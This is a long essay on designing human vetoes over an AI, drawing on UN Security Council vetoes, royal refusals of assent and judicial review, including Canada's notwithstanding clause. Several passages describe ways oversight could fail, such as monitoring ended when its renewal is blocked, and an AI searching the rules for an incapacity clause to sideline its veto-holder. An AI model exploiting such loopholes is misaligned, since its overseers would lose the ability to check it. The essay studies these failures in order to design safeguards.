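The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members and needs nine votes to adopt a resolution. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block one by voting against it, unless it concerns only procedure.

The governments that drafted the UN Charter in 1945 gave the five permanent members of the Security Council a veto for practical reasons, not because they expected them to judge well. They thought that using force against a great power would mean another world war, and that no great power would join an organisation that could commit it to fight against its will. The United States had never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. Smaller countries objected to the veto at the founding conference in San Francisco, but they were told, in effect, that without the veto there would be no charter.

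The reasoning behind the UN Security Council veto in 1945 would give a veto over a global AI to whoever could wreck the project by leaving it, such as a country that hosts most of its data centres. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted to choose a Last Judge for tolerance and broad-mindedness. Giving the veto to those who could wreck the project may be necessary to get it started, but it gives no reason to expect them to use the veto well.

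By the end of 2025, the Soviet Union and Russia had cast more than 120 vetoes, the United States more than 80, Britain about 30, China about 20 and France fewer than 20. (Totals depend on whether one counts votes on amendments and on new members.) Britain and France had not cast a veto since 1989. Both have signed a 2015 code of conduct that asks states not to vote against credible action to stop mass atrocities. Russia, the United States and China, which still use the veto, have not signed it.

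In April 2022, the General Assembly, which includes all UN members, adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote, after a campaign led by Liechtenstein. The resolution requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the situation, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. The Assembly cannot overturn the veto, but the country that cast it has to expect public criticism.

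Between the adoption of the resolution and the end of 2025, vetoes still blocked more than fifteen drafts, including seven in 2024. The prospect of a debate may have discouraged other vetoes, which would leave no record. But having to explain a veto is clearly not enough to restrain a government that can't lose its seat and believes its interests are at stake.

In March 2024, Russia vetoed the annual renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions themselves have no end date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could block. The same voting rule protected the sanctions and ended the monitoring because only the monitoring needed renewal. If an AI's monitoring team needs annual approval, anyone who can block that approval can end the monitoring.

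### Five ways for an AI veto to fail

These cases suggest five kinds of failure. The last two columns give a safeguard that people tried against each one and how it turned out.

| Failure | Example | Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disuse until the power is only formal | Belgium and Luxembourg | popular votes on the veto, in Liechtenstein | the prince's threat remained credible |
| Bypass when someone uses it | Belgium, 1990 | changes to the veto need the holder's consent, in Luxembourg and at the UN | Henri consented; the UN's five kept their vetoes, but others found ways around them |
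| Bribery or coercion of one member | Poland | majority voting under a confederation | reforms passed, then Russia invaded |
| Deadlock | Poland and the Security Council | the General Assembly takes up the matter | it can recommend action but not order it |
| Incapacity or disputed succession | Leopold III of Belgium | a vote of both chambers to restore the king | five years of exile, then violent unrest |

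If an AI's veto-holder has approved everything for ten years, engineers may treat the first refusal as a malfunction to work around. Former Belgian prime minister Jean-Luc Dehaene recalled that King Baudouin "took us all by surprise" when he refused to sign a law (VRT NWS, *Boudewijn, the king who followed his heart*). An annual drill could prevent this problem. The holder would block a real but unimportant output, and the staff would check that it stopped. Regular public votes on the veto, as in Liechtenstein, would keep it legitimate, but they would also tempt a holder to avoid unpopular refusals just before a vote.

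A veto can survive disuse. Royal Central reports that the prince of Monaco recently refused to let a bill become law, although such refusals are almost unheard of in modern European monarchies. Monaco's constitution clearly gives him this power. Britain and France could still use their UN Security Council vetoes after decades without doing so. It helps a veto survive if its wording is clear and its holder is hard to replace.

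In 1950, members of the United Nations found two ways to bypass a veto. The Soviet Union had begun boycotting the Security Council that January because a government that had fled to Taiwan still held China's seat. It was therefore absent in June, when North Korea invaded the South and the Council recommended military help for South Korea. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the others decided that an absent member had not cast a veto. The Soviet delegate returned in August, and in November the General Assembly gave itself a procedure for recommending action, including the use of force, whenever a veto stops the Council from acting.

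How well this procedure works depends on who supports it. In 1956, Britain and France vetoed resolutions on their attack on Egypt. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force, and both countries withdrew under heavy American pressure. In March 2022, after a Russian veto, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

A rule meant for absence or illness can therefore be used to get around a veto without overturning it. For an AI, the rule should say what silence means for each kind of output. In Liechtenstein, a law fails if the prince doesn't approve it within six months. That default would suit an irreversible plan but not an urgent order to open floodgates. Nobody who wants the output approved should be able to declare the veto holder unable to decide, as Martens's ministers did. That includes the AI, which might search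 the rules for such a clause more thoroughly than any minister would.

**Bribery and coercion.** Suppose a committee of five reviews the town AI's outputs, and each member independently has a 5% chance of giving in to a bribe or threat. If only one member holds a veto, a landowner who wants to block a good plan has a 5% chance of succeeding. If any one of the five can block the plan, the chance rises to 23%. If blocking it takes three members, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

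If the landowner instead wants a harmful plan approved, and honest members would always block it, letting any member block is the safest arrangement. The plan would pass only if all five members gave in, and the chance of that is about one in three million. The chance is still 5% with a single veto holder, and about 0.1% when blocking takes three votes. Poland's neighbours wanted the Sejm to do nothing, so letting any member block was the worst rule available. Besides having lower error rates, requiring three votes protects reasonably well against both pressure to block and pressure to approve.

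Secret voting would also help, because a briber could not check whether a member had voted as agreed. It works only if several members must agree to block a plan, because when one vote is enough, the briber can check by seeing whether the plan went ahead. But secrecy prevents the kind of public questioning that resolution 76/262 requires, so the committee might keep individual votes secret while publishing its joint reasons.

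For ten years after World War II, the United States and the Soviet Union kept blocking each other's candidates for UN membership. In 1955 they settled much of the dispute with a package that admitted sixteen countries at once. Bargains like this can end a deadlock, but people with vetoes may then block acceptable proposals to have something to trade. Members of a committee overseeing an AI could do the same if they hold separate vetoes and care about different outputs. Giving the whole committee one joint veto would leave each member much less to trade.

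Belgium first used its constitution's clause on a king's inability to reign in 1940, when the invading Germans took Leopold III prisoner. The ministers exercised his powers from exile, and in 1944 parliament made his brother Charles regent. American troops freed Leopold in May 1945, but many Belgians resented his conduct during the war. The constitution didn't specify how a king's inability to reign ended. That July, while Leopold was still abroad, parliament passed a law requiring a vote of both chambers together to restore him.

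His opponents could then keep him out of the country by not holding the vote. In March 1950, 57.7% of Belgians said in a national consultation that he should resume his powers. In Flanders 72% were in favour, but voters in Brussels and the Walloon cities were strongly opposed. Leopold returned in July, after his supporters won an election, and strikes broke out within two days. Police killed three demonstrators near Liège. On the night of 31 July, he agreed to hand over his powers to his son Baudouin, and he formally abdicated a year later.

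The 1945 law settled who decided, and it is still in force. But politicians wrote it during the dispute, when everyone could see whom it would hurt. Before appointing a veto-holder, a town should decide who can declare that person unfit, who acts in the meantime and how the person gets the power back. It should also require independent medical evidence, since a majority vote alone would let the holder's opponents call a disagreement an illness.

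A veto can also belong to an institution that splits or changes hands. The government in Taiwan kept China's permanent seat on the UN Security Council, with its veto, until the General Assembly gave the seat to the government in Beijing in October 1971. The Communists had won the civil war 22 years earlier. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Russia told the UN that it was continuing the Soviet membership, and no country objected. If the company or public body that holds a veto over an AI breaks up, several successors may claim the veto, and the AI should not choose among them.

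Luxembourg considered a stricter answer to a head of state who fails to act. Under a 2018 draft that Meyers describes, if a grand duke didn't perform his duties, the government could ask parliament to treat him as having abdicated, which would take a qualified majority. Luxembourg's revised constitution came into force in July 2023 (Wiss, 2023, *In Luxembourg, modernized constitution comes into force*).

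Such a rule makes sense for someone whose only duty is to sign, but it would destroy a real veto if a refusal counted as failing to act. Refusal and inaction are easy to confuse. The legal scholar Luc Heuschling, in the title of *Un nouveau type, insolite, de refus de sanction* (2020), treats both monarchs' refusals as a new type, refusal by "inaction". An AI's veto-holder should therefore have to give an explicit yes or no by a fixed date. A holder who keeps missing the date can lose the job, but one who says no on time should not be dismissed for that answer.

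## What gives a small body the right to overrule the majority?

When King Baudouin refused to sign a law, his ministers got round him within a week, but when the US Supreme Court strikes down a law, its ruling usually stands. Like the king, the justices are unelected, and they serve for life. Their power to set aside laws, called judicial review, is probably the closest working example of a veto over decisions made in everyone's name, and legal scholars still disagree about what could justify it.

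The American legal scholar Alexander Bickel named this problem the "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in 1962. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, quotes his complaint that a court which strikes down a law defeats the representatives of "the actual people of the here and now". Bickel knew that legislatures represent the majority imperfectly, but he thought judicial review was still "a deviant institution in the American democracy", whatever political scientists discovered about how legislatures work.

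### "Why them? Why not me?"

Waldron, a legal philosopher, turned this complaint into a full argument. It applies to courts that can make a law a dead letter, and not to courts that only check whether officials obey the law. He imagines a society that meets four conditions:

- It has a working democracy, with a legislature that all adults elect.
- Its courts also work well, though the judges don't represent voters.
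- Most citizens and officials care about individual and minority rights.
- They still disagree, reasonably and in good faith, about what those rights are.

A society whose members disagree about which laws violate rights can't settle its disputes with the rule that a law stands unless it violates rights. It needs a procedure that the losing side can also accept.

Some reasons for choosing a procedure concern its results, and others concern who is entitled to decide. Waldron gives the example of a parent and child on a bus. Another passenger might judge better whether the child deserves punishment, but the decision still belongs to the parent.

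He then imagines a citizen who has lost a dispute about rights and asks why these people should decide, and why those who agree with her didn't count for more. If a legislature of 500 made the decision, there are decent answers to both questions. She helped to elect it on the same terms as everybody else, and majority voting gives each opinion the most weight it can have while all opinions count equally.

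Nine judges can justify their authority less well than a legislature can. Elected politicians chose them, but this connects them to voters much more weakly than legislators are connected. The judges also settle disagreements by majority vote, sometimes by five to four. Majority voting is fair among people with an equal right to a say, but judges sit on a court to do a job and represent nobody.

This unfairness might be worth accepting if courts gave better answers. Their defenders point out that judges see how a law affects a real person, work from a written list of rights and have to explain their decisions. Waldron replies that by the time a case reaches the highest court, campaigners have often picked the plaintiff to suit their argument, and little of the person's own situation remains. He also thinks that old legal texts distract judges from the moral question. The Supreme Court's opinion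 in *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion case, ran to about 50 pages, but only a few paragraphs dealt with the moral issues. The House of Commons debate on those issues in 1966 filled about 100 pages of the official record, and opponents of legal abortion praised the debate even as they lost.

That comparison shows Parliament on one of its best days, when the parties let their members vote as they liked. Waldron admits that legislatures can also act out of panic or prejudice. But he only needs to show that the evidence about results is inconclusive, because the arguments about fairness then decide the matter.

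*In Defense of Judicial Review* objects that this isn't enough, because someone who cares about rights must also show that the loss of fairness outweighs any improvement in results. Hutchinson (2009), arguing from the other side, doubts that anyone has reliable grounds for calling one answer about rights correct. If no one does, a veto-holder who blocks an AI's output to protect someone's rights can claim only to disagree with it, not to have caught a mistake.

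### A second veto against the worse mistake

Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, grants for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at working out what rights people have, but questions why a society should have to choose between them. If the government can act only when both think an action respects people's rights, fewer violations will get through, although the courts will also block some laws that violate no rights. This is worthwhile if violating a right is worse than protecting it too much, the same trade-off between misses and false alarms discussed earlier.

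All the jurors on an American federal jury must agree before they can convict, so each has a veto. A majority vote would probably produce more correct verdicts, but it would also convict more innocent people, and most of us think that is a worse mistake than acquitting the guilty.

Fallon argues that this reasoning does not justify adding more and more vetoes, because false alarms do harm too. A new veto is most useful if its holder tends to notice what the others miss. He thinks judges do, because they see how a law affects particular people in situations legislators may not have foreseen, and because their training makes them alert to rights.

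A Last Judge would not have this advantage, because it would rule before the launch, when the AI hasn't harmed anyone who could bring a case. A body that heard residents' complaints after each output took effect would be much more like Fallon's court, but it would act too late to prevent irreversible harm.

His argument also assumes that government action threatens rights more often than inaction does, and that certain rights matter more than the majority's claim to govern itself. He calls his case "uneasy" because people can reasonably reject such premises. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not forbid slavery in the federal territories. The court's veto did harm by blocking legislative action that would have protected people.

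Fallon accepts that his argument fails when both sides can plausibly claim that their basic rights are at stake. For example, a ban on hate speech may protect a minority while restricting speakers, so too much protection for one group's rights leaves the other group with too little. He tentatively suggests that the court should either stay out of such cases or let the legislature have the last word.

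Designers can use Fallon's argument to decide which outputs need a veto. If the river town's AI proposes a dam, 45 people may lose their land, but if somebody blocks it, other people may drown. An extra veto is not the safer choice here, so the argument doesn't support one. It does support a veto if the AI proposes to read everybody's private messages to measure their values more accurately, because a mistaken veto would make the measurements somewhat less accurate, while a mistaken approval would take away the residents' privacy.

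He also argues that such a veto need not be unfair. Few people object to letting a single juror prevent a conviction, or letting unelected Federal Reserve officials set interest rates, because those arrangements serve a purpose people accept. A citizen may have good reason to respect a decision she dislikes if it came from institutions that protect rights well, even if she had no vote on it.

But Fallon assumes that a majority or supermajority chose to create the veto. Liechtenstein's voters approved their prince's veto, but no electorate has approved OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust, so this part of his defence doesn't apply to them.

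### Does an AI deserve the same deference as a legislature?

The case against a veto looks stronger for a value-aggregating AI than for a legislature. Representatives who win just over half the districts, with just over half the votes in each, can pass a law even though little more than a quarter of voters chose them. An AI could count every resident on every question, so the town could tell a citizen on the losing side that everyone, including her, had taken part in the decision.

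That answer works if the AI counts what people say they want. If it acts on what they would want after learning more and thinking longer, she can now ask how anyone knows she would want this. The AI counted a vote she never cast, and she can't check the prediction behind it. Bickel worried about the actual people of the here and now, and they may well side with the veto-holder. If the river town votes for the dam and the AI proposes the levee anyway, the person who blocks the levee is defending the majority's stated choice.

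The AI may also resemble a court more than a legislature. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay Caputo wrote in 2024 (Caputo, 2026), compares AI models with judges. A judge applies patterns from earlier cases to a new one, and a model does something similar with patterns from its training data. When the patterns allow several answers, both need values to choose among them. Caputo cites Bickel on the danger that anyone with such power may use it against the public's wishes.

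On this view, the AI is already an unelected interpreter of the town's wishes before a human blocks anything, and the veto-holder is more like an appeal court than a court that strikes down laws. The comparison only partly supports the veto-holder, because an appeal court applies the same law as the court below it and has to explain where that court went wrong, whereas a Last Judge can veto without giving a reason.

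Waldron says that his argument depends on his four assumptions, so it matters which of them hold for an AI.

The first was a working elected legislature. He doesn't require perfection, but the system must aim to treat citizens as equals, and they must be able to repair it. An AI that counts stated preferences could come close if residents could change the counting rule by an ordinary vote. An AI that extrapolates people's wishes under a rule that nobody can change falls far short, because its designers decided whose values to count and how to measure them, and residents can't vote the designers out. Residents also have no opposition party to argue against the AI's proposal before it takes effect.

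The second assumption was that the courts work well. Waldron grants this so that he can attack judicial review at its best. Courts hear both sides, publish their reasons and refer to their earlier decisions, and higher courts can correct lower ones. Nobody with a veto over an AI has such a record, and OpenAI's committee has delayed models without the public learning why. The failure of this assumption counts against the veto even if the AI represents people badly because, as Waldron points out, a bad legislature doesn't make the judges any better.

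The third was that most people care about rights, including other people's. A legislator who cares about rights can vote against a popular but cruel proposal, but a counting rule gives selfish or hostile wishes the same weight as generous ones unless its designers build in a concern for rights.

To tell when this becomes dangerous, Waldron separates the people who lose a vote from the people whose rights it affects. People can lose a vote without being oppressed. On abortion, for instance, there are many women and many men on each side. He reserves "tyranny of the majority" for cases in which the two groups are the same people and the decision is unjust. In the river town, the 45 people who vote against the dam are the same 45 whose land it would flood. That doesn't prove the dam is unjust, but the landowners have better grounds for wanting protection than people who have merely lost a vote.

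The fourth assumption, reasonable disagreement, is the most likely of the four to hold, since humanity disagrees about rights at least as much as any one country does. It supports Waldron's side, because if people reasonably disagree about a right, a veto-holder's view of it is just one more opinion.

But Waldron also gives a reason to distrust some extrapolations. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he expects sensible people to go on disagreeing about moral questions like abortion even after free and full discussion. CEV is supposed to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If an AI reported that nearly everyone would share one view of abortion, then either Rawls was wrong about how deep such disagreements go or the AI had misread people. A veto-holder could reasonably treat sudden agreement on an old moral dispute as a warning sign. Agreement about how long a levee lasts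 would be much less suspicious, because new facts often settle questions of that kind.

Waldron's argument is therefore a serious objection to vetoing an AI that counts stated preferences under a rule the public can change, but a much weaker objection to vetoing one that acts on extrapolated wishes under a fixed rule. Even in the second case, the weakness of the objection doesn't give any particular person the right to hold the veto.

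### A veto limited to faults in the count

The legal scholar John Hart Ely wanted courts to have a narrower role. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026) traces his theory to a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court case about economic regulation. In the footnote, Justice Harlan Stone suggested that courts should look more closely at laws that burden "discrete and insular minorities", because prejudice may stop ordinary politics from protecting them.

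Ely's 1980 book *Democracy and Distrust* developed this into a general rule that courts should step in when the political process breaks down in one of two ways. The people in power may be "choking off the channels of political change" to stay there. Or everyone may have a vote, but the majority's representatives keep putting a minority at a disadvantage, out of hostility or a refusal to see what the two groups have in common. A judge who corrects such failures is meant to repair the process and leave the choice of values to the voters.

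Waldron thinks Stone's footnote describes very well the exceptional cases in which judicial review might be defensible. He adds that judicial review helps only if the judges don't share the majority's prejudice. Judges can protect an unpopular group without fear of losing an election, but if ordinary people are more sympathetic to that group than the judges are, elections will protect it better. The same would be true of anyone who held a veto over an AI and couldn't be voted out.

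For an AI that aggregates values, Ely's approach suggests limiting the veto to faults in whose values the AI counted, how it measured them or how it combined them. Suppose the town's AI surveys residents by telephone and fails to reach 12 of the 55 who want the dam. The levee then beats the dam by 45 to 43. The veto-holder can see that 12 people are missing without having an opinion on dams. They can block the result until somebody has asked those 12, and the town then builds whatever wins the new count. The duplicate dam site that tipped the Borda count is a similar fault.

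A veto like this gives its holder much less chance to impose their own wishes. It also fits Fallon's advice that an extra veto should go to someone who notices what others miss, because the town could choose a person good at checking surveys and voting rules.

Katyal argues that AI systems need their own version of Ely's theory, since groups missing from the training data are in much the same position as groups missing from politics. In one case, a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities had her public health funding cut from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. That was too little for her to keep living in her family's home. A federal court agreed with her challenge because the contractor had neither disclosed which factors the algorithm used nor explained her result. The court could reject the process without deciding how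 much care she deserved.

Other faults are harder to separate from questions of value. Katyal distinguishes mistakes in collecting data, which better methods can often correct, from data that faithfully record an unfair world. If a company has mostly promoted men, an AI trained on an accurate record of its promotions will learn that men are more likely to succeed. To correct that, somebody has to decide which promotions would have been fair.

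The same difficulty arises over who counts. The 12 residents without a working telephone number clearly belong in the survey, but the 11 farmers downstream may not if the designers left them out on purpose. A veto-holder who calls their exclusion a fault is deciding who should have a say in the town's affairs, which is a major value judgment. Settling a dispute between majority rule and the Borda count also requires a value judgment. The narrower veto therefore works best if the public has already settled the rules, so that the holder checks only whether the AI followed them.

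It also misses some of the worst outcomes. An AI can count every vote correctly and still let a united 51% hurt the other 49%. Ely's theory would allow a veto if the majority is acting out of hostility, but the veto holder would then have to judge people's motives. Critics have long complained that Ely cared too much about process and too little about rights themselves, and Katyal thinks they have a point.

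If an AI acts on extrapolated wishes and wrongly predicts what people would want, it has made a measurement error, so Ely's approach covers the case in principle. But the error is harder to confirm. The veto-holder can telephone the 12 missing residents, but has no way to ask the people they would have become whether the prediction was right.

A veto holder who hates the result may also look harder for faults than one who likes it. The town could reduce this problem by having someone check the survey and the counting rule before anybody sees the result. That person might miss a fault that only an absurd result would reveal, so there is still some reason to let a second person look at the output.

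### Governing people who can't follow the reasons

Waldron and Fallon both assume that citizens can understand the decisions in dispute. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026), Rost asks what happens when they can't. Rost imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one limited field, such as checking that countries comply with treaties. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI and must regularly renew its mandate, and the AI is at least trying to do its job.

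Rost puts this AI through six tests, after first trying each one on an existing institution.

| Test | Main question | Existing example | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | sentencing software in Wisconsin | fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | central banks | depends on technical progress |
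| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people contest and control its power over them? | European Commission | fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | national parliaments' objections to EU laws | fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of the system cope if it breaks down? | financial regulation after 2008 | fails, but better design might help |

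The subsidiarity test shows how a limited mandate can grow. If the AI does its first job very well, elected governments may sensibly hand it a second and then a third. Each step is democratic, but after enough of them the governments may have little left to decide.

The legitimacy test relies on Rawls's idea that political power needs reasons that all citizens can assess. Rost separates reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Wisconsin's courts used sentencing software whose workings were hidden only because its maker claimed a trade secret. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but it wouldn't help if no human could follow the AI's reasoning.

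According to Rost, theories of legitimate government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, an assumption left unstated because it had always been true. This similarity also keeps different checks independent of one another. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question and replace its governors. If nobody can judge how well a much more capable AI is doing, all these checks weaken together.

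One objection is that an AI Rost defines as beyond human understanding was bound to fail tests from democratic theory. Rost replies that the tests are not biased, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. This reply is only partly convincing, because tests can be fair to institutions such as central banks and still have a predetermined result for this AI.

The argument also leaves out the difference between finding an answer and checking one. Most people can check a finished sudoku they couldn't have solved. Engineers might likewise confirm that a levee design will hold, even if they could never have invented it. But nobody has a similar way to check a claim about what the townspeople would want after a thousand years of thought. Rost's worry therefore seems much more serious for an AI that extrapolates people's wishes than for one that designs what they asked for.

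### Knowing better and being in charge

Even an AI that is always right would need more than that to have authority. The philosopher David Estlund calls the contrary view the "expert/boss fallacy", which Rost explains as the step from knowing more to having a right to rule. Knowing what people themselves want does not give a value-aggregating AI that right either, just as a woman who can predict her husband's vote perfectly still may not cast it for him.

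Estlund's point counts equally against a human veto-holder. Once people have agreed to have a Last Judge, the tolerance Yudkowsky wanted in one is worth looking for, but being tolerant doesn't give anyone the right to block anything. If the judge has that right, it comes from the people who appointed the judge and from what they asked the judge to do. Fallon's jurors likewise aren't thought to be wiser than their neighbours, and their power to prevent a conviction comes from a law that the public can change.

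The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority might justify giving experts a veto. In Rost's summary, Raz thinks an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They don't have to follow its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. A flood AI that has kept the town dry for ten years could perhaps earn some authority this way. So could a committee that has reviewed the AI's outputs for just as long, if the town can see which ones it blocked and what happened afterwards. A Last Judge decides only once, so people would have no record to judge.

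The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A perfectly kind AI would still dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Rost adds that the usual remedies, such as replacing officials or narrowing their powers, may not work when the domination comes from the gap in ability between the AI and the people.

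An unaccountable human with a veto also dominates people. Suppose someone in the river town has an absolute veto for life and never has to give reasons. They may not have blocked anything in ten years, but everyone near the river still has to stay on good terms with them, because people could die if they refuse during a flood. A veto gives them less power than the AI has, but that matters less when doing nothing is the worst option.

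Domination by a human is at least easier to remedy. Residents can understand a person's reasons, limit the grounds for a refusal, set a term of office or appoint somebody else. This would be much harder with an AI that understands them far better than they understand it. That is a good argument for some human check on the AI, provided that whoever holds it can judge the AI's outputs. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands had the formal power to stop them, but it was little use because they couldn't tell when to use it.

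This argument also bears on who should control the veto. Pettit holds that a state's citizens should have an equal share of control over those in power. If a company appoints the veto-holder and only the company can remove them, the arrangement fails that standard even if every decision they make is right.

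## Can a reviewer object without having the last word?

Waldron argues only against courts that have the final say in striking down a law. In Canada, the United Kingdom and a few other places, judges can find that a law violates people's rights, but an ordinary majority in the elected legislature can keep the law in force. The American legal scholar Mark Tushnet calls this weak-form review. A body that reviewed an AI's outputs on these terms could say publicly that an output was unjust, but it couldn't impose its view.

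What matters most is what happens if politicians do nothing after a ruling.

| Country | If politicians do nothing after a ruling | To keep the law, they must |
|---|---|---|
| United States | the law loses its effect | amend the constitution |
| Canada | the law loses its effect | pass a declaration by simple majority, and renew it at least every five years |
| United Kingdom | the law stays in force | do nothing |

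A British ruling of this kind doesn't block anything, so it isn't a veto. A Canadian ruling is a veto, though a simple majority can override it for a limited time.

### Canada's five-year clause

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the notwithstanding clause, lets the federal parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights. The Charter has been part of Canada's constitution since 1982, and Department of Justice Canada's *Section 33* describes the clause as unique among the constitutions of democracies. The declaration must be made expressly in an Act, according to the Library of Parliament's *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter* (2018). A minister can't issue one as a regulation, and a government can't claim that a law implies one. LawNow, a legal education magazine, points out that the declaration can't apply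 retroactively.

The clause covers the fundamental freedoms in section 2, such as religion and expression, the legal rights in sections 7 to 14, such as protection from arbitrary detention, and the equality rights in section 15. It doesn't cover the right to vote and stand for election, the right to schooling in a minority language, or the rule that a legislature must normally face an election within five years. A majority can therefore set aside many rights, but it can't use the clause to override the voting rights and election rule that let voters remove it.

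Each declaration lapses after five years at most, so voters normally get an election before it runs out. The new legislature can renew it, and the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Notwithstanding Clause* (2019) notes that renewals are unlimited. A legislature can use the clause to revive a law that judges have struck down, or to protect a law before any judge has reviewed it.

Quebec used the notwithstanding clause in 1988 to pass a new version of a law that allowed only French on commercial signs, after the Supreme Court ruled against the original. The province didn't renew the law when the clause's five-year limit ran out, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *What is the Notwithstanding Clause* (2018) recounts. It let other languages back onto signs as long as French was more prominent. An expiry date makes this kind of retreat easier, because politicians can let an unpopular decision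 lapse without admitting that it was wrong.

### The ruling on Bill 21

In 2019 Quebec used the clause in the second way, to protect Bill 21, which bars teachers, police officers and some other public workers from wearing religious symbols at work. On 27 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld nearly all of the law. Seven judges heard the case and wrote four opinions. The votes below come from a summary by the court's staff, *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), and from CBA National's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026).

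| Question | Judges who said yes, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Did Quebec use the clause validly? | 6 |
| Does the Charter's guarantee of sex equality defeat the clause? | 3 |
| May judges declare a violation even if the clause protects the law? | 4 |
| Should the court make such a declaration about Bill 21? | 3 |
| Is the ban on face coverings invalid for members of the legislature? | 7 |

Chief Justice Richard Wagner, writing for three judges, held that a legislature may use the clause before any court has ruled and without meeting "any substantive justification requirement". The legislature alone decides whether to use it. *Dark Magic, and Its Unmasking* (2026), a post on the Canadian public-law blog Double Aspect, reports that a narrow majority also refused to read unwritten limits into the clause.

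The second question arose because section 28 guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women "notwithstanding anything in this Charter". The Charter has two provisions that each apply in spite of others, and nothing in it ranks them. An early draft made section 28 give way to section 33, but the drafters dropped those words after women's organisations campaigned against them. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, thinks this history shows that sex equality was meant to be safe from section 33. Wagner saw no sign that the campaigners wanted protection against sex discrimination to rank above protection against other kinds, and three more judges agreed that section 28 doesn't override section 33. Anyone who lets an assembly override an AI's reviewer, and also lists rights that nobody may override, should say which rule takes priority.

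All seven judges agreed that the ban on face coverings in the legislature violated the right to stand for election. The notwithstanding clause can't override that right, so this part of the law is invalid even if Quebec's politicians want to keep it.

Four of the seven judges thought that courts can declare a violation after a legislature has used the clause, and all four thought that Bill 21 violated someone's rights, yet the court declared nothing. Wagner and two colleagues thought that courts have no such power. Justices Karakatsanis, Kasirer and O'Bonsawin would have declared that the law violates religious freedom, free expression and equality. Karakatsanis wrote that declarations can "promote democratic accountability by informing citizens" of what their representatives have done. Justice Martin, the fourth, saw no need for a declaration because she would have struck the law down under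 section 28.

A panel reviewing an AI could run into the same problem, because voting on each question can give a different result from voting on the final order. It would be safer for the panel to vote first on whether an output violates anyone's rights, and only then on what to do about it.

Commentators disagree about what the court decided. Mach (2026), in *SCC’s Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses*, treats the power to make declarations as settled, and one lawyer she interviewed expects more people to go to court now that they can win a declaration. Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that there is a binding decision. Of the four judges who accepted the power, only Kasirer held that the notwithstanding clause stopped the court from striking down the ban on religious symbols, so only Kasirer had to decide whether to make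 a declaration instead.

The next case may settle the dispute over declarations. The court will hear a challenge to a 2023 Saskatchewan law that stops children under 16 from changing their names or pronouns at school without a parent's consent on 22 and 23 March 2027 (The Canadian Press, *Supreme Court sets March date to hear challenge of Saskatchewan's pronoun law*, 2026). Saskatchewan also used the clause, and Hartery says that declarations are the only real issue left in the appeal. Martin retired on 30 November, so of the nine judges who will sit, three are against declarations, three are for them and three haven't given a view. Either side needs two of those three for a majority.

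### What became of 63 British declarations

Under the UK's Human Rights Act 1998, judges must try to interpret a law in a way that fits the European Convention on Human Rights. If they can't, a higher court may make a declaration of incompatibility to notify Parliament of the conflict. The law stays in force, even against the person who won the case, and neither the government nor Parliament has to act. The Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025) lists what had happened to every declaration by 31 July 2025.

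| Outcome | Declarations |
|---|---|
| a higher court overturned it | 13 |
| Parliament had already changed the law | 5 |
| Parliament or ministers changed the law afterwards | 27 |
| the government took other measures | 1 |
| still open | 17 |

Only 28 declarations both needed an answer and had received a final one, and the law changed in 27 of those cases. The exception was a 2007 Scottish ruling against the ban on prisoners voting. The ministry says "various measures" dealt with it, but most convicted prisoners still can't vote.

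Higher courts overturned 13 of the declarations, about a fifth of the total. These mistaken declarations did fairly little harm because the laws stayed in force in the meantime. In February 2024, for instance, a judge declared it discriminatory to deny a review of the minimum sentence to some people who had committed murder as children. The Court of Appeal disagreed thirteen months later, and nobody had to change the law and then change it back.

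When the judge is right, though, people must keep living under an unjust law. In 2021, a judge in Northern Ireland found it an affront to transgender people's dignity that they had to prove they had a "disorder" to get legal recognition of their gender. More than four years later, the government still said only that it would "consider how to address" the ruling. The ministry lists seven declarations as under consideration, which can feel much like a refusal to the people waiting.

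### The case for letting politicians answer

In *The New Commonwealth Model of Constitutionalism* (2013), the legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum presents these systems as a middle way between courts with the final say and legislatures that nobody reviews. Politicians consider rights before passing a law, judges consider them again if somebody complains, and politicians then reconsider the law in light of the ruling. Judges can point out people whom the legislature overlooked, and the legislature can keep a good law that the judges misjudged.

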